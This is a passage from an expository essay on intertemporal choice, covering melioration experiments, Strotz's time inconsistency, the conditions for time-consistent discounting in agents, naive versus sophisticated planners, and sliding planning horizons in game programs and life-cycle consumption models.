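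Herrnstein and colleagues then varied the conditions, using a "money machine" on a computer screen. In several experiments, one option always delivered its coin two seconds sooner than the other, but choosing it lengthened later waits. Someone who always chose it would get a coin every six seconds, or 150 coins in the 900 seconds of play. Someone who never chose it would get one every four seconds, or 225 coins. In another version, every coin took the same time to fall but the values varied, and one option's coin was always worth 0.3 cents more than the other's. The table gives the average share of choices, late in the session, that went to the option with the better immediate payoff. The best policy was to avoid that option until the last few choices.

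| Condition | Share of choices for the better immediate payoff |
|---|---|
| Coin values vary, last 10 choices count | 31% |
| Waits vary, last 3 choices count | 46% |
| Waits vary, last 10 choices count | 78% in one experiment, 85% in another |
| Waits vary, no hint | 86% |
| Waits vary, vague hint | 73% |
| Waits vary, explicit hint | 40% |

People did much better when they could read the payoffs as numbers and when the effects of a choice passed quickly. But they fell far short of the best policy even when only their last three choices, covering about 15 seconds, affected the payoffs.

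These results do not show that people generally meliorate. An experiment with 64 subjects, designed to resemble overwork, used differently shaped payoffs. A maximiser would have chosen the right-hand key, which stood for time at home, in 86% of choices, and a meliorator in 20%. On average, people chose it 70% to 80% of the time when payoffs depended on their last six choices, and 60% to 70% when they depended on the last twenty. Herrnstein and colleagues themselves call melioration inadequate as a general theory of human choice, since people avoid drugs for fear of addiction and eat little during the day to enjoy dinner more.

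One experiment tested whether impatience was to blame. In it, 64 people played once to earn coins and once to lose as few as possible. Picking the quicker coin lengthened every later wait, so the way to lose coins slowly was to keep picking it. Impatience would therefore help when people were losing coins and do harm when they were earning them. People did choose slightly better when losing, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.07$), so impatience seems to have played a small part at most.

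Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, also had people choose between an option with a higher immediate payoff and one that paid more overall. Across four experiments, people chose as rational choice theory requires when the payoffs varied in size, but meliorated when they varied in probability. They found that practice without rewards could overcome melioration. A lasting preference for immediate rewards would not obviously depend on whether payoffs differed in size or in probability, whereas it is easier to learn from visible amounts. But feedback does not always help. Neth, Sims and Gray, in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, gave people frequent feedback on expected and optimal gains in a variant of the task, and performance still settled below the optimum.

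### What the players could have known

Sims and colleagues argue that researchers judge the players in these experiments by information the players did not have. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, an agent knows the possible outcomes of a choice and can quantify them, while under uncertainty it does not know all the possible outcomes. The experimenter knows how past choices affect payoffs, but the player has to discover this.

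In their own experiment, 12 students each made 800 choices between two buttons, each of which paid either two cents or nothing. If a student had pressed the maximising button $n$ times in the last ten choices, that button paid with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{n}{10}$. The other button's probability was always higher by $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Always maximising would earn $10.67 on average and always meliorating $5.33. The students earned $7.72 on average and pressed the maximising button 46.4% of the time. Seven clearly favoured melioration and three maximising.

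Sims and colleagues then gave each student's choices and rewards to a statistical model of an ideal learner, which had to infer how many past choices mattered, which histories were equivalent, and how often each button gave a reward in each situation. There are 1,024 possible histories of ten choices, but only eleven situations that differ in their rewards. For roughly the first 200 choices, the evidence best supported the hypothesis that past choices did not matter. After 400 choices, an ideal learner with the same experience as about half the students would have concluded that pure melioration gave the most reward in the long run. The student who maximised least and the one who maximised most were both choosing nearly optimally, given what each had seen.

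This is a serious objection to calling meliorators irrational. But as Sims and colleagues acknowledge, it depends partly on the assumptions built into the learner, since a learner that initially gave more weight to the true payoff rule would have learned faster. They also do not examine whether the students explored well, and exploring would have cost little. A student who had been meliorating throughout could expect about 3.3 rewards from the next ten choices. Switching to the other button would bring 3 on average, a loss of less than one cent, and staying with it for another ten choices would bring about 6.7. The student could not have known this beforehand, but with 800 choices to make, a run of twenty was reasonable to try.

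Uncertainty also does not fully explain the results of an experiment in which Herrnstein and colleagues told 12 people that repeatedly choosing one dispenser would speed up both, and that repeatedly choosing the other would slow both down. Only three came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some of those who ignored this hint said they had not believed it, or that the payoffs they saw had made them doubt it, which fits Sims and colleagues' account. Others could state a reasonable rule afterwards but had not followed it. The four authors could not agree on whether the experiment was stronger evidence for a failure of understanding or of motivation. Sims and colleagues also mention studies in which recovering drug addicts and people with high impulsivity scores meliorated more than others did.

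Much of the melioration in these experiments probably occurred because people did not know how the payoffs worked, and the rest because of some other weakness. The evidence does not support a claim as strong as Herrnstein's 1991 speculation that people always meliorate and are rational only incidentally. The evidence is compatible with Elster's presumption, because a person who is able to wait will still take the smaller gain if she does not know that a larger one is coming.

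### Purposes as patterns

The psychologist Howard Rachlin thought single choices are often the wrong thing to examine. In his teleological behaviourism, a purpose is a pattern of behaviour over a long period, not a state inside the agent that causes each act. Anscombe's man at the pump could say, when asked, that he was keeping the house supplied, but for Rachlin that purpose would consist in his going out to pump, week after week, whenever the water ran low. Similarly, one evening without a drink does not make someone sober, because sobriety is a pattern that lasts for months.

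Ainslie (2003) explains in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* that Rachlin contrasted choosing case by case with choosing overall patterns. Rachlin believed that a pattern can come to have a value of its own, much as a symphony becomes more rewarding than the sum of its parts. A recovered addict may then refuse a drug because she would hate to spoil her record of abstinence.

The agent choosing between A and B does not need to think this way. Except near the end, each B leaves it 3 units better off than an A would, whatever else it chooses, so it can decide case by case as long as it counts the later effects. Patterns matter more where a single act makes no difference. Adding up the consequences of each extra second gives the web-surfer with the unwritten memo no reason to stop. Valuing a good afternoon's work might give her one, but the puzzle can return, because one more second online does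 not spoil an afternoon either. Rachlin's suggestion works best for patterns that a single lapse plainly breaks, such as total abstinence.

Rachlin's view of purposes is also hard to apply to lives that end early. A woman who gives up drinking on Monday and dies in an accident on Wednesday seems to have had the purpose of staying sober, but she never established a long pattern of sobriety. He could reply that she had also cleared the alcohol from her cupboards and joined a support group, and that these acts belong to a pattern, but the pattern would still have lasted only three days.

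Ainslie grants that Rachlin says where the extra motivation to resist temptation comes from, but he doubts that a taste for unbroken patterns is strong enough, since most people would not say they feel distaste for the temptations they resist. He thinks grouping choices together can help, but because of how steeply people discount rewards as the delay grows.

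## Which ways of weighting the future keep a plan stable

An agent can discount the future steeply without changing its mind. The agent that halved the weight on utility with each period of delay ate far too much too soon, but it kept to its plan. Whether a plan is stable depends on how the weights at different delays compare with each other. In the earlier choice between 110 dollars in 31 days and 100 dollars in 30 days, many people change their minds a month later. Suppose a woman multiplies the value of money $n$ days away by $1/(1+0.2n)$. Economists call weights of this shape hyperbolic. At first she prefers the 110 dollars, which is worth 15.3 to her, while the 100 dollars is worth 14.3. Thirty days later she prefers the 100 dollars, which is now worth 100, while the 110 dollars is worth 91.7. She switches because an extra day's wait reduces the value by a sixth if it starts now, but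 by less than 3% if it starts in a month.

### Strotz's three cases

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) distinguished two reasons for giving a future date more weight. He might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or because it is only a week away. Only the second kind of weight can upset a plan, because it changes as the date gets nearer, while the birthday matters as much in January as in August.

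In Strotz's model, a consumer spreads a fixed stock over a fixed period. Under the plan that is best at the start, one more unit has the same weighted value at every date. When the consumer works out the plan again later, he measures the weights from the new date, so he generally gets a different answer even though he has learned nothing new. Strotz thought it would be irrational to keep to the old plan merely because it used to be the best one.

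An example from Lattimore and Hutter illustrates the three cases he described. In period 1, an agent can take a reward of 4, or take 1 and then choose in period 2 between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 in period 3. In period 1 it gives periods 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. In period 2 it gives periods 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

- *The agent does not notice the conflict.* It takes 1 now and means to collect 1 and then 3, which is worth 9 by its present weights. In period 2 it prefers the immediate 3. It ends up with 1 and 3, which its weights in period 1 value at only 5.
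- *The agent binds itself.* If it can remove the tempting option in advance, it gets the full 9.
- *The agent plans consistently.* If it cannot bind itself but foresees what it will do, it takes the 4 now, worth 8.

An agent in the first case is a naive planner. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift if he overvalues the near future, since he keeps resolving to start saving next month. A naive planner who gives more weight to later dates is a miser, who saves for a treat but keeps putting it off.

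Strotz found many examples of people binding themselves in advance, such as joining the army or a Christmas club, a savings scheme that people join despite its low returns. He chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves much more if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are not, they also pay to keep their options open.

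### The condition for a stable plan

Strotz's weights depended on delay. Lattimore and Hutter let them change with the agent's age in any way at all. An agent of age $k$ gives weight $d_t^k$ to date $t$, and its plans are stable in every environment exactly when, for each age $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k \, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k .$$

Growing older may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it may not change any of them relative to the others.

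It is easy to see why this is enough. Suppose a course of action brings rewards $r_k, r_{k+1}, \dots$ from period $k$ onwards. Its value at age $k$ is

$$\sum_{t \ge k} d_t^k r_t = \alpha_k \sum_{t \ge k} d_t^1 r_t ,$$

which is a positive constant times its value by the weights of age 1. The same constant multiplies the value of every other course of action, so the order in which the agent ranks them stays the same. The argument also works for expected rewards when the outcome is uncertain.

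The condition is necessary. Suppose it fails and, for simplicity, that all the weights are positive. Then some pair of dates $s$ and $t$, both still to come at age $k$, has a different relative weight at age $k$ than at age 1. Let the agent choose between a reward $r_s$ at date $s$ and a reward $r_t$ at date $t$. It is indifferent at age 1 when $r_s/r_t = d_t^1/d_s^1$, and at age $k$ when $r_s/r_t = d_t^k/d_s^k$. These ratios differ, so for rewards whose ratio lies between them, the agent prefers one option at age 1 and the other at age $k$. A stable agent must therefore keep the relative weight of every pair of dates the same, as the condition requires. In the dollar example, the woman is indifferent at a ratio of 0.97 from a month away and 0.83 on the day. The ratio she is offered, 100/110, is about 0.91, which lies between them, so her preference reverses.

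A fixed lifetime meets the condition with $\alpha_k = 1$, but a sliding horizon fails it, because only the date that newly comes within the horizon gains weight each period. At worst, an agent with a sliding horizon can put off a reward for ever.

The condition also implies that any weights on calendar dates keep plans stable if the agent never revises them. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a similar result in continuous time, part of which he credits to a neglected 1976 paper by Burness. One of his examples is an agent that always values summer above winter. In another, the weights have a hyperbolic shape but depend on age, with an agent of age $k$ giving weight $k/t$ to age $t$. A 20-year-old gives half weight to being 40, and a 40-year-old gives two-thirds weight to being 60. This agent becomes more patient as it ages, and its weights fall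 to a half at twice its present age, much like people who plan about as many years ahead as they have lived. Its plans are still stable because $k/t$ is $k$ times the weight $1/t$ that it gave at age 1. Drouhin shows that plans can also stay stable when tastes change with age, provided that what the agent will enjoy at 60, for example, does not depend on when it makes the plan.

Weights that nearly meet the condition cause little loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter can bound how much the agent loses through later changes of plan, judged by the weights it used in period 1. The bound is the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different ages, so rounding errors are harmless. A sliding horizon adds a whole unit of new weight every period, so the bound does not guarantee that such an agent's loss is small.

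### Weights that depend only on delay

Now suppose, as Strotz did, that the weight on a date depends only on how far away it is. Write $w(n)$ for the weight at a delay of $n$ periods. Date $t$ is $t-1$ periods away in period 1 and $t-2$ periods away in period 2, so the condition requires

$$w(t-2) = \alpha_2 \, w(t-1) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 2 .$$

Each weight equals the previous one divided by $\alpha_2$. With $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$, this gives $w(n) = \gamma^n w(0)$, so the weights must be geometric. Conversely, geometric weights meet the condition, because each period that passes multiplies all the remaining weights by $1/\gamma$.

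Strotz reached the same conclusion in continuous time and called it the harmony case. He explained intuitively that 1957 and 1958 must have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956. He saw no reason for people to have such weights naturally. He supposed that most are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. A constant chance of dying would also produce geometric weights.

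### An agent that cares only about the present

An agent with a sliding horizon of one period gives the present a weight of 1 and everything later a weight of 0, so it never makes a plan it could break. But it fails the condition, because its weight on date 2 changes from 0 in period 1 to 1 in period 2, and no constant times 0 equals 1.

The explanation is that in period 1 this agent is indifferent between all courses of action that differ only from period 2 onwards, but in period 2 it prefers some of them to others. Lattimore and Hutter let an arbitrary rule choose between equally good policies. In their proof, however, they compare the whole set of best policies at each age, so a shift from indifference to preference counts as a change of mind.

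A looser standard would call a plan unstable only if a strict preference later reverses. To meet it, for any two ages, the agent's earlier weights on the dates that remain must be either proportional to its later weights or all zero. An agent that cares only about the present meets this standard, but one with a sliding horizon of two periods does not. In period 1 it prefers half a unit at date 2 to a whole unit at date 3, and in period 2 it prefers the whole unit. The looser standard seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by changing a plan. But an agent can meet it and still plan badly, since one that cares only about the present would eat all 64 units of food in the first period and then starve.

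### Stationarity and constancy over time

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) sets out to separate time consistency from two other properties that people often confuse with it. Suppose a woman must choose between 100 dollars on one day and 110 dollars on the next. On 1 June she makes this choice once for 1 and 2 June and once for 1 and 2 July. On 1 July she chooses again for 1 and 2 July.

- *Stationarity* requires her June answer about June to match her June answer about July.
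- *Time invariance* requires her June answer about June to match her July answer about July.
- *Time consistency* requires her June answer about July to match her July answer about July.

If any two of these properties hold, all three answers agree, so the third property holds too. This is the idea behind Halevy's theorem.

An agent can have just one of these properties. The agent with a sliding horizon is time invariant, because it treats delays the same way every period, but it is neither stationary nor consistent. An agent with a fixed lifetime of four periods is consistent but lacks the other two properties. In period 1 it prefers 2 units at date 4 to 1 unit at date 3. If both rewards come one period later, it prefers the smaller one, because date 5 lies beyond its lifetime. This is a sensible response to an end date. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that time consistency has some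 intuitive appeal and stationarity has none, which seems right for any life that ends.

A researcher who asks all the questions on one day tests only stationarity, and has to ask again later to test consistency. Halevy tested both and found that at least half of his subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so their preferences must have changed over time for some reason other than a special weight on the present. A bias towards the present is therefore probably not the main source of inconsistency, at least among Halevy's subjects.

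### Naive and sophisticated savers

Suppose an agent has 60 units of food for three periods, with logarithmic utility as before. In every period it gives the present a weight of 1 and each later period a weight of ½. In period 1, a naive planner eats 30 units and plans to eat 15 in each of the other two periods. But in period 2 it gives that period twice the weight of period 3, so it eats 20 of the remaining 30 units and leaves 10 for period 3.

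A sophisticated planner knows that it will later eat two-thirds of whatever it leaves. If it eats $c$ now, it can expect

$$\ln c + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big[\tfrac23(60-c)\big] + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big[\tfrac13(60-c)\big] .$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the fractions ⅔ and ⅓ only add constants. The agent maximises $\ln c + \ln(60-c)$, so it also eats 30, then 20, then 10. It dislikes the way it will divide the rest, but eating more or less now would not help.

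The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this equality holds for logarithmic utility whatever the weights. In each period, both planners eat a share of the remaining stock equal to 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the weights on later periods. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls the resulting plan effectively consistent, because an agent whose tastes never changed could have chosen it. Here, that agent would have permanent weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three dates, and no one could tell it from the two planners by their meals alone.

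Pollak also found a mistake in Strotz's account of consistent planning. Strotz had concluded that a consistent planner behaves as if he had geometric weights that fall at the same rate as his true weights do at the present moment. The food example shows the mistake, although Strotz worked in continuous time. The meals drop by a third and then by a half, but geometric weights would make them drop by the same proportion each time. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, later answered Pollak's criticism by treating consistent planning in continuous time as a game between successive selves.

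Such games can have more than one solution. In Ekeland and Lazrak's model of economic growth, successive governments can settle on many policies, depending on what each expects the next to do. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, therefore argues that consistent planning needs a stricter test than checking that no self gains by deviating alone. Lattimore and Hutter see the ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent weights. In the food example, however, backward induction from the last meal gives only one solution.

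The equality between the two planners depends on logarithmic utility. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, studied the wider family

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta} ,$$

where a higher $\theta$ means that the agent minds uneven meals more. Logarithmic utility is the case $\theta = 1$. They proved that the sophisticated planner saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one when $\theta$ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1. The shares are equal in the last two periods, and at earlier ages if the two planners expect the same later choices. For the agent with 60 units, the meals are as follows.

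| $\theta$ | Naive planner eats | Sophisticated planner eats |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 40, 16, 4 | 41.38, 14.90, 3.72 |
| 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 20, 10 |
| 2 | 24.85, 20.59, 14.56 | 24.64, 20.72, 14.65 |

The direction of the difference does not depend on the weights, and it holds even for agents that overvalue the future. Groneck and colleagues point out that if a person knows she is biased towards the present, her later selves will be sophisticated too. Saving more to make up for the bias, as one might have expected her to do, would be a response to naive later selves.

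Which planner saves more depends on $\theta$. The two planners differ only in how they expect to divide the food they leave. The naive planner expects the division that is best by its present weights, and the sophisticated planner expects a worse one. Leaving $R$ units has value $A R^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where $A$ depends on the division, so an extra unit left is worth $A R^{-\theta}$. A worse division lowers the total value. If $\theta$ is below 1, a lower total means a smaller $A$, so saving an extra unit is worth less. If $\theta$ is above 1, the denominator is negative, so a lower total means a larger $A$, and saving an extra unit is worth more.

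The difference may be small in practice. When Groneck and colleagues calibrated a model of a whole life with $\theta = 2$, a standard value in macroeconomics, the sophisticated planner consumed 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. With $\theta = ½$, a value common in finance, the difference was very large. The theorem also requires the share of wealth each self consumes not to depend on how much wealth it has. With uncertain wages and limits on borrowing, the share does depend on wealth, so an agent can influence its later choices through the wealth it leaves. Even Pollak's equality fails in a three-period model where income in the last period is uncertain.

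### Better by which self's standard?

With only three periods, sophistication cannot make the agent worse off by its period 1 weights, because both planners would divide whatever is left after period 1 in the same way. It can make the agent worse off by other standards, such as the plain sum of lifetime utility. When $\theta = ½$, the sophisticated planner leaves its second self 18.6 units instead of 20, which lowers that sum from 24.65 to 24.44. Equal meals would give 26.83. When $\theta = 2$, sophistication raises the sum slightly.

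Adding a fourth period can reverse even the first self's ranking of the two courses. If the agent has 64 units for four periods, with $\theta = ½$ and the same weights, the naive planner eats roughly 36.6, 18.3, 7.3 and 1.8 units, and the sophisticated one 39.4, 16.9, 6.1 and 1.5. By the weights of period 1, the naive course is worth 20.43 and the sophisticated course 20.38. Foresight helps the first self choose, but it also leads the second self to eat a larger share of what it inherits. The first self would do best, at 20.45, if it alone had foresight.

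Binding raises the same question more sharply. In the logarithmic case with 60 units, the first self would give up as much as 1.7 units to guarantee that it eats equal amounts in periods 2 and 3. Even after that loss, the plain sum of utility would be higher than without binding. But the second self would rather eat two-thirds of what is left, so binding makes it worse off by its own weights.

Strotz compared such an agent to a line of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate for a year and then dies. Each would weigh his own interests against the others' differently, and nobody outside the family could say whose wishes should count. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, avoid the conflict by interpreting the same behaviour as that of an agent with one lifelong ranking, in which having a temptation available is itself bad. Locking the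 food away then benefits the agent by the standard of every period, and eating two-thirds of it is the best the agent can do once the food is within reach. Both interpretations fit the agent's choices, so those choices cannot settle whether the second self loses anything.

Strotz made the practical suggestion of trusting Mr Smith to divide his resources between 1960 and 1970, provided the arrangement did not begin for a couple of years. The agent with weights of 1, ½ and ½ treats all periods after the present one alike, so here the suggestion amounts to giving every period equal weight. The right standard would then be the plain sum of utility, which each self would accept for every period except its own. This compromise is attractive, but it assumes that people judge best when they decide well in advance, and the self that has to go without can dispute that. Strotz doubted that the ethical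 question had an answer.

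## Planning a fixed distance ahead and planning again

An agent with a sliding horizon changes the weights it gives to future rewards as it ages, so its plans are unstable. How much reward it loses as a result depends on the problem it faces, and in the worst case it loses all the reward it could have earned.

### Always stopping next time

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent chooses in each period whether to wait or to stop. Waiting gives no reward. Stopping after $t$ periods of waiting gives a reward of $(t+1)/(t+2)$ and nothing afterwards. The reward is therefore 1/2 for stopping at once, 2/3 after one wait and 3/4 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1.

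Suppose an agent has a sliding horizon of two periods. In period 1, it can stop for a reward of 1/2 or wait and get 2/3 in period 2, so it waits, planning to stop then. In period 2, it can stop for 2/3 or wait and get 3/4 in period 3, so it waits again. The same thing happens every period, so it never stops and earns nothing. The agent compares the rewards correctly each time, but wrongly predicts that it will stop in the next period.

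A longer horizon does not help. An agent that looks 100 periods ahead plans to stop in the hundredth, but it plans again every period, so its stopping point is always 99 periods away and it never stops. An agent that cares only about the present does better than either, because it stops at once and collects 1/2.

An agent with no cut-off that multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each period of delay behaves differently. In period 1, it values stopping after 0, 1, 2 or 3 waits at 0.50, 0.60, 0.6075 and 0.583 respectively, and later stops at still less, so it plans to wait twice and then stop. After two waits, it compares 0.75 now with $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for waiting once more, and it stops as planned. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten periods waits until the last one and gets 10/11. Like the agent with the sliding horizon, it always plans to stop in the last period it can see, but it reaches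 that period because its end date is fixed.

The agent with the two-period horizon delays endlessly because it combines equal weights with a moving cut-off. If it multiplied next period's reward by 0.9, it would stop after two waits, as the agent with no cut-off does. Lattimore and Hutter conclude more generally that cutting off time-consistent weights at a fixed depth does little harm if the depth is large enough.

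This matters for many programs that play games such as chess, because they search a fixed number of moves ahead and search again after every move. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare among them, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example. A chess win is worth no more on move 60 than on move 40, so postponing it gains nothing and may give the opponent time to escape.

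A milder problem can happen when delay carries no penalty. A user of a computer-chess forum complained, in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique*, that the program Leela Chess Zero gave away pieces needlessly in won endgames and played properly only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was near. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does not search to a fixed depth, and one user's complaint is weak evidence, but the behaviour resembles that of the agent with a fixed lifetime, which has no reason to act before its last chance. *On the Road to Perfection* (2021) reports that Leela's developers added an output that predicts how many moves remain. A program can use such a prediction to prefer quicker wins.

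### The food example with a short horizon

In most problems, a sliding horizon does less harm. For example, if the agent with 64 units of food, four periods to live and logarithmic utility has a horizon of two periods, it plans in period 1 to eat 32 units now and 32 in period 2. But in period 2 it can also see period 3, so it splits the remaining 32 units equally between the two and eats 16. In period 3 it has 16 units left and can see that period 4 is its last, so it eats 8 units in each of periods 3 and 4.

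The agent therefore eats 32, 16, 8 and 8 units, instead of 16 every period. This gives it the same lifetime utility as a steady 13.45 units per period, so the short horizon is equivalent to losing about 16% of its food. With a horizon of three periods, it would eat 21.3 units and then 14.2 in each remaining period. That gives the same utility as a steady 15.7, which is equivalent to losing less than 2%.

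The loss grows with the length of the life. If the same 64 units had to last ten periods, an agent with a two-period horizon would eat half its remaining stock in each of the first nine, and would have only an eighth of a unit to eat in each of the last two. This would be as good for the agent as eating 1.5 units every period, when it could have eaten 6.4. The loss arises because the agent treats food left over at its horizon as worthless, and assigning that food a suitable value would remove it.

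### A working life planned ten or twenty years at a time

Unlike this agent, a worker receives most of her wealth as wages. In *Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle* (working paper 2004, journal version 2007), the economists Caliendo and Aadland studied a worker with a sliding horizon to explain a puzzle about household spending. In the standard model, people plan over their whole lives, and spending rises steadily if the interest rate exceeds their impatience and falls steadily if it does not. Actual household spending rises and then falls, peaking at about age 45 to 50.

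The model's worker starts at 25 with no savings, earns 40,000 dollars a year and retires at 65. Her savings earn 6% a year, and she discounts the future at 3% a year. Her wage never changes and she faces no uncertainty, so a hump in her consumption can't come from either wage changes or uncertainty. At every moment she makes a new plan, the best one for the next $x$ years, counting only the wages she will earn in that time and intending to spend all her savings by the end of it.

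By Caliendo and Aadland's formulas, with a ten-year horizon, she spends at a rate of about 36,500 dollars a year at 25. She plans to increase this by 2% a year, to 44,600 dollars at 35, when her savings would run out. But she replans continuously, so she follows each plan only for its first instant. At 35 she is actually spending about 39,700 dollars a year and has about 26,000 dollars saved. Caliendo and Aadland call the path she follows an envelope of the plans because it joins their starting points.

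While retirement is beyond her planning horizon, her spending rises. Each plan starts with modest spending so that she can spend more later, but she never reaches the years in which she meant to run her savings down, so each new plan starts from a larger balance. Once she is within ten years of retirement, her plans begin to include years without a wage, and she keeps cutting her spending as they include more of those years. Her spending peaks when retirement first enters her horizon, at age $65-x$.

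| Horizon | Age at peak | Spending at peak | Peak relative to age 25 | Spending at 65 | Savings at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 55 | 42,300 | 1.16 | 23,000 | 190,000 |
| 15 years | 50 | 42,900 | 1.22 | 27,900 | 315,000 |
| 20 years | 45 | 41,700 | 1.23 | 32,300 | 445,000 |

Caliendo and Aadland compare the ratios with two estimates from household data, 1.1 and 1.34. The ratios for all three horizons fall between these estimates, so the height of the hump hardly helps to choose a horizon. The age of the peak is more informative and suggests a horizon of 15 to 20 years. The model makes the peak too sharp, but averaging over workers with different horizons smooths it.

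The short horizon explains why this worker's spending falls, but not why it first rises. If the interest rate equalled her impatience, she would spend exactly her wage until retirement came into view, and her spending would then fall without first rising. The shape of spending also depends on what the planner ignores. The household in Feigenbaum (2015), *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, foresees all its income but values consumption only over the next 19 years. Its spending falls steeply until age 61 and then rises, the reverse of a hump. The agent with the food is closer to this household, because it sees its whole stock from the start and begins by eating too much.

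Park (2012), in *Intertemporal Choices with Temporal Preferences*, objects that Caliendo and Aadland chose their horizons arbitrarily and took the interest rate as given, which makes it easy to fit the data by adjusting the worker's tastes. In Park's model, wages and the interest rate depend on how much everyone saves, and income changes with age as it does in the United States. Horizons from 5 to 26 years still produce a hump in spending. A horizon of 18 years best fits the whole spending path, while 20 years best fits the age of the peak and 22 years its height. Park and Feigenbaum (2018), in *Bounded rationality, lifecycle consumption, and Social Security*, also settle on 20 years, and find that adding public pensions, the risk of death or a bias towards the present does not change the age of the peak much.

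Park and Feigenbaum say that surveys support a horizon of this length, but the survey figures in Caliendo and Aadland's paper fit it less well. In the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans, about 9% of households reported a planning horizon of around a year, 35% a few years, 32% five to ten years, and only 8% more than ten. When Caliendo and Aadland gave the workers in their model roughly this mix of horizons, they still found a hump, but it peaked a few years later than with equal numbers of 10-, 15- and 20-year planners. The horizon that fits the spending data best is longer than the one most people say they have, though people may mean something different by a planning horizon from what $x$ measures.

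### Other causes of the same hump

Several other mechanisms can produce a hump in the spending of people who plan for their whole lives. A young worker who expects higher wages may want to spend some of them now but be unable to borrow, so her spending rises only as her income does. She may also save in case she loses her job, and spend more once she has built up a reserve. The risk of death can also make her spending fall later in life. If she cannot insure against dying with money unspent, the hazard rate (her risk of dying at each age) acts like extra impatience. Her spending rises while the interest rate exceeds the sum of her impatience and the hazard rate, and falls once the hazard rate has grown enough to push that sum above the interest rate.

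The hump also has psychological explanations. *Consumption Habits and Humps* (Kraft, Munk and colleagues, 2016) derives it from habit formation, and *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Life-Cycle Consumption* (Pagel) derives it from people's dislike of falling short of what they expected. A bias towards the present can also produce a hump, but *How the Future Shapes Consumption with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Feigenbaum and Raei, 2023) shows that the weights must meet a stronger condition than present bias alone.

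The hump has so many possible explanations that it is weak evidence for any one of them. Feigenbaum proves that if the interest rate is constant and utility has the power form used by Groneck and colleagues, then for any household that keeps revising its plans, a household with stable plans could have the same spending at each age. In that case, more spending data of the same kind would not tell the two apart. A researcher would have to ask households at several ages how much they intend to spend at 60, for example, and see whether the answers change.

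Feigenbaum's proof covers households that take all their future income into account. Caliendo and Aadland's worker does not, so her response to news could reveal her short horizon. Suppose the government announces that it will cut pensions in thirty years. A worker who plans for her whole life starts saving more at once, even if her borrowing is limited. A worker with a ten-year horizon does not respond for twenty years, until the cut comes within her horizon.

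Researchers can already test for short horizons by looking at how people spend windfalls. Someone who spreads an unexpected sum over the next few years, rather than the rest of her life, will spend a large part of it soon. So will someone who was short of cash and could not borrow. But Boutros (2023), in *Windfall Income Shocks with Finite Planning Horizons*, points out that households with plenty of liquid savings also spend a lot of a windfall, which borrowing limits cannot explain. This is better evidence for short horizons than the hump is, although it does not show how long the horizons are. Boutros does not fix their length, and neither do Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani (2022), in *To Plan or Not to Plan*, where households choose how far ahead to plan.

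A savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow could help distinguish people with short horizons from hyperbolic discounters. Workers who join agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. Cottle Hunt and Findley (2020) calculate that the scheme generally makes people with short horizons better off, and helps those with the shortest horizons most. Earlier work had found that it leaves the spending of hyperbolic discounters unchanged unless credit markets work badly. Many low savers have joined willingly, but both kinds of people might do so, so the test is whether members' spending changes over the following years or whether they undo the scheme by saving less elsewhere.

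### What the agent could notice

The agent that always means to stop next time has the clearest evidence that it won't follow its plan, since it breaks the same plan in every period. Lattimore and Hutter work out what it would do if it foresaw its own choices. Two patterns are possible, stopping in any odd-numbered period or in any even-numbered one. Under the even pattern, the agent in period 2 expects that if it waits, it will wait again in period 3 and stop only in period 4, which is beyond its horizon. It therefore takes the 2/3. In period 1 it foresees this and waits. Under the odd pattern it stops at once for 1/2. Without foresight it would earn nothing, so both patterns leave it better off. Since the agent in period 1 moves first, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it would pick the even pattern.

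Foresight does not change what the agent with the food eats when its utility is logarithmic, so its meals are still 32, 16, 8 and 8 units. If it minds uneven meals more, with $\theta = 2$, foresight helps a great deal. The agent still cares no more than before about periods 3 and 4, but in period 1 it cares about the meal in period 2 and knows that it will then eat only part of what it has left, so it leaves more. It eats roughly 25.1, 16.1, 11.4 and 11.4 units, which is worth as much to it as a steady 14.4 units per period, compared with 11.6 without foresight.

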